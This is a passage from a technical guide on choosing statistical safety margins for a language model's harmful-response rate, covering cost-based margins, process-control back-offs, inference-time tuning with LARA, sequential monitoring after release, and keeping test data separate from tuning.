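The 5% failure probability in this example is a convention, but a developer can also derive one from costs. Let $e$ be the amount by which the estimate is too low and $m$ the margin. Suppose that overshooting the limit by a point costs $k$ times as much as falling short of it by a point. The expected loss is then

$$k\,\mathbb{E}[\max(e-m,0)]+\mathbb{E}[\max(m-e,0)].$$

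Raising $m$ slightly saves $k$ per point whenever $e$ is larger than $m$, and costs 1 per point whenever it is smaller. At the best margin the two effects balance, so $k\Pr(e>m)=\Pr(e<m)$, and therefore

$$\Pr(e\le m)=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With $k=19$, the margin should cover the error 95% of the time. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, the margin should be 1.6 points. Conversely, a developer who accepts a 5% failure probability is acting as if a point of overshoot were 19 times as bad as a point of unused room.

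Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a vendor who must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing demand. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (2024) writes the same fraction as $c_u/(c_u+c_o)$, where $c_u$ and $c_o$ are the costs of stocking one newspaper too few and one too many.

The rule assumes that the developer knows the shape of the error distribution. In 1958, Herbert Scarf solved the problem for a vendor who knows only the mean and the variance. Minimising the worst-case cost formula in *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) gives a margin of

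$$m=\sigma\,\frac{k-1}{2\sqrt k}.$$

| $k$ | Error covered | Margin, normal error | Margin, unknown shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 19 | 95% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 99 | 99% | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 3.1 | 15.8 |

The margins are in points, for an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the percentages in the second column apply only to the normal case. The shape of the error distribution hardly affects the margin when $k$ is 9, but it is the main influence when $k$ is 999, because the margin then depends on extreme errors that nobody has enough data to describe. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) reports that critics sometimes call Scarf's rule conservative, yet the rule limits only the expected loss. At $k=19$, the error still exceeds the margin 19% of the time under the worst distribution. Guaranteeing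 at most 5% would require a margin of 4.36 standard deviations, by Cantelli's inequality.

People will also disagree about $k$, because no market sets a price between the burden on users who get refusals and the harm to victims of harmful answers. In the table, someone who thinks $k$ is 9 and someone who thinks it is 99 differ by one point of margin if the error is normal. If better measurement halves the standard deviation, they differ by half a point, so it may be easier to shrink the error than to settle the argument.

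The rule also assumes that every extra point adds the same loss. *A new generalized newsvendor model with random demand* (2020) models both losses as a power of the distance. If both grow with the square, $k$ is 19 and the error is normal, the best margin is only 1.1 points, because large margins are heavily penalised too. So harm that grows faster than linearly doesn't automatically justify a larger margin.

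Irreversible harm is a more basic problem for an expected loss, because many small gains in usefulness can offset a rare disaster. If the disaster can't be undone, many people would reject that trade however large the gains. Letting $k$ grow without bound doesn't help, since the margin then grows without bound too.

### A fixed limit or a weighing of costs

Some would therefore drop the weighing and use a fixed worst-case limit. Outsiders can check such a limit without knowing anyone's $k$. It is also harder to loosen. A developer who loses revenue from refusals but doesn't suffer the harm has a reason to choose a low $k$, and can keep lowering it as deadlines approach. And a person harmed by an answer gets nothing from the helpful answers given to others.

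Lost output is worth weighing when choosing a margin, because it can vary greatly from one process to another. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) added margins to the controllers of two simulated chemical processes. In the first, the share of runs that broke a constraint fell from 82% to 1%, and output fell by about 2%. In the second, that share fell from 44% to 9%, but output fell by 22%.

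Even a fixed limit requires some weighing of costs. No finite test can prove that a rate is below 5%, so somebody has to choose a failure probability, and that choice implies a $k$. A reasonable compromise is to fix the limit and use costs to choose the failure probability and the operating point within the limit. Costs can then justify a target stricter than the limit, but never a looser limit. If the harm is irreversible, whoever is responsible for the limit should also choose the failure probability.

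### Spend on margin or on data

The developer can often reduce the margin by collecting more labels. The table repeats the calculation above for larger tests. Its last column uses the invented reward curve from the previous section, in which the best reward at a rate of $r$ percent is $10\sqrt{r-1}$.

| Human labels in the final test | Sampling margin | Target for training | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
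| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 2.3% | 11.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 points | 3.1% | 14.5 |
| 16,000 | 0.3 points | 3.6% | 16.0 |

Halving the sampling margin takes four times as many labels. The first 3,000 extra labels raise the reward by about three units, and the next 12,000 raise it by half as much. More labels cannot raise the target above 4.0%, because they don't reduce the allowance for changed prompts.

If a judge does the labelling, extra labels don't reduce its errors either, so the money is better spent paying people to check a few hundred of its decisions.

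### Tune the back-off in process control

Chemical engineers have long dealt with limits on temperature, volume and concentration that an uncertain process might break. They call the safety margin a back-off and set it by trial in a simulator.

In *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) first train a controller with no back-off and simulate it many times. They use the gap between the average constraint value and a high percentile as a first guess at the back-off. They then scale that guess up or down, retrain and simulate again. After each round they compute a binomial lower bound on the share of runs that satisfy every constraint, and a search algorithm picks the next back-off to bring that bound as close as possible to the required share. Each round starts from the previous controller, so later rounds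 take little computation, and the researchers never needed more than 13 rounds.

Their test process grew algae for a blue pigment, and the constraints had to hold in at least 99% of runs. The controller without a back-off satisfied them in 51% of runs. The tuned controller satisfied them in all 1,000, but the final pigment concentration fell from 0.167 to 0.163. In a harder version, the team had to learn the process from a few recorded runs. The share of runs that satisfied the constraints rose from 24% to 97%, above the required 95%, and the concentration fell by about a tenth.

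Pan and colleagues can change the back-off without retraining either network, because their controller picks each action by maximising a learned value subject to a learned constraint plus the back-off. They adjust it with a root-finding method until the violation rate reaches the target. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) starts from the Cantelli margin, which tends to keep processes far from their limits, and tunes a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the margin.

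The same search works for fine-tuning. Suppose that enforcing an average cost score of −3 gives a violation rate of 3.1% on the development set, and enforcing −4 gives 1.9%. For a target of 2.3%, linear interpolation gives an estimate of −3.7, and the developer can continue training from the policy trained at −4, which is the nearer of the two.

The method works much less well for language than for chemistry, though. A simulator can produce another 1,000 runs for almost nothing, whereas another 1,000 human labels cost as much as the first 1,000. Each rate measured on 1,000 labels is off by about half a percentage point, so after a step or two the search mostly follows noise. Replacing the people with a cost model makes the runs cheap again, but the cost model's errors then affect the search, just as a simulator's errors affect an engineer's back-off.

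### Change one number at inference time

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) introduced LARA, which adjusts the balance between reward $R$ and cost $C$ without changing the model's weights. In its simplest form, the model writes 20 responses to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$, so the developer only has to choose $\lambda$.

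In theory, the expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search finds the value that just meets the limit. The search uses 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, scored by the reward and cost models. To add a margin to $\lambda$ itself, LARA repeats the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which takes about two minutes, and uses the 97.5th percentile of the results. LARA presents this margin as a precaution and proves nothing about it.

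For Llama 3.2-3B, tightening the limit on the average cost score had these effects:

| Limit | $\lambda$ | Average cost score |
|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.0 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.0 | No value works | |

$\lambda$ increased tenfold over the last quarter-point before −4.5, a sign that the model had almost no safer responses left to choose from. A sweep like this takes little compute and can do the second step of the procedure before any training.

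LARA has the same weakness as Safe RLHF: it controls only the average score from a learned cost model. Its theory covers choosing among complete responses, and the version that steers the model token by token is a heuristic. GPT-4o-mini's harm scores for the chosen responses barely changed between a $\lambda$ of 0 and a $\lambda$ of 2. The team attributes this to GPT-4o-mini rating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. That is plausible, but the harm scores would also have barely changed if LARA had lowered the cost score without much change in real harm. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model as LARA does not, also achieved a better balance in both evaluations. LARA is best suited to a quick correction, followed by a new test on human labels.

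### Monitor with repeated looks

After release, the developer will want to check the harm rate every week or every day, and each look counts as a separate test. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect in a simulated comparison of six equally good models. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the standard methods were wrong in fewer than 4% of runs with one planned look, but in 30% to 51% with 200 looks. A method built for continuous monitoring was wrong in 1.6%.

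*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that such methods remain valid whenever the user chooses to stop, for any reason. One way to build one is to bet against the claim that the policy is within its limit. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each randomly sampled, human-labelled response. A harmful response doubles the stake, and a harmless one cuts it by 5.3%. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

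$$0.05\times 2+0.95\times 0.947=1,$$

so the bet is fair, and at lower rates it loses money. A fair or losing bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 into 20. The developer can therefore raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20 and look as often as they like, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Kotte's betting test from the conformal section uses the same idea in reverse, to certify that a rate is low.

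If the rate has risen to 10%, the alarm takes about 150 labels on average. A rise to 6% takes about 3,000, even with smaller bets designed to catch it. Long safe periods shrink the stake to almost nothing, which delays the response to a later rise. The developer can instead start a new bet each month and split the false-alarm probability over the year. Each stake then has to reach 240, and catching a rise to 10% takes about 265 labels.

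The monitor in *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) tracks several groups of users at once. It splits the failure probability among the groups and among all possible numbers of observations, and it approves the system only if every group's ceiling is within the threshold. But its guarantee holds only if each group's harm rate never changes, so the monitor can miss a recent increase after months of safe data.

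Changing the model also requires recalibration. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) describes a document-retrieval system with a target miss rate of 10%. After a smaller language model replaced the original, the miss rate was 9.9% with a threshold set on fresh calibration data, but 16.4% with one based on the old model's scores.

Watching the overall rate doesn't stop individual harmful answers. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate an alarm that can interrupt a response while the model is still writing it. They recommend the stricter high-probability threshold when a single violation would be serious and calibration data is plentiful. Their alarm caught nearly all harmful responses with a classifier trained for that kind of data, but fewer than 80% with a general-purpose one.

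Some revisions don't need harm labels. The one-point allowance in the running example is based on the assumption that risky prompts would make up at most 14% of traffic, and a topic classifier can track that share daily. If the share passes 14%, the developer can tighten a filter or raise $\lambda$ before the harm rate reaches the limit. If it stays near 10% for a year, the developer can shrink the allowance and give the next policy a higher target.

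### Keep the test out of the tuning

A test is no longer valid once the developer has retrained the policy on the prompts it failed. Suppose a policy fails with 31 harmful responses, two over the pass mark. The developer reads them, retrains the policy to handle those prompts and runs the same test again, which now finds 22. The drop mostly reflects the prompts the developer just fixed, and is little evidence that the policy gives fewer harmful responses to other prompts.

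Chen and Li found a case where reusing test data is safe, but their guarantee requires the developer to fix the recipe for an update before seeing the test scores. They construct an example in which the guarantee fails when the developer uses the scores to help choose the update.

The developer therefore needs three separate sources of labels: a development set for tuning back-offs, filters and $\lambda$; a test set for one decision; and a stream of recent conversations for monitoring. After a failed test, the developer can add the test set to the development set.

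The failure probability has to be divided among repeated attempts, even if each attempt uses a new test set. Planning for two attempts lowers the pass mark in the example from 29 to 27.

### Match the method to the situation

| Situation | Method | What it guarantees | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can label the final test | Exact binomial bound on fresh responses | Rate under the limit with 95% confidence | Changed prompts; disputes about what counts as harm |
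| Only a judge can label it | Judge-error correction, then a bound | The same, if the judge's error rates still hold | Harm the judge misses only in the new policy |
| A few severe harms matter most | CVaR limit | A cap on the average cost of the worst cases | Wrong severity scores |
| Training reaches unfamiliar responses | Pessimistic cost estimate | Usually nothing provable for neural networks | Mistakes that all the cost models share |
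| Many releases with an adjustable filter | Conformal risk control | Expected rate under the limit, averaged over calibrations | A single release can be over |
| One important release with a filter | Risk-controlling threshold | Rate under the limit with 95% confidence | Changed prompts |
| Simulations are cheap | Tuned back-off | The required share of simulated runs complies | Differences between the simulation and real use |
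| No time to retrain | LARA | Average cost score near its limit, for whole responses | Cost model errors; rare severe harm |
| The policy is in use | Betting test on random labelled samples | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however many looks | Small or gradual rises |
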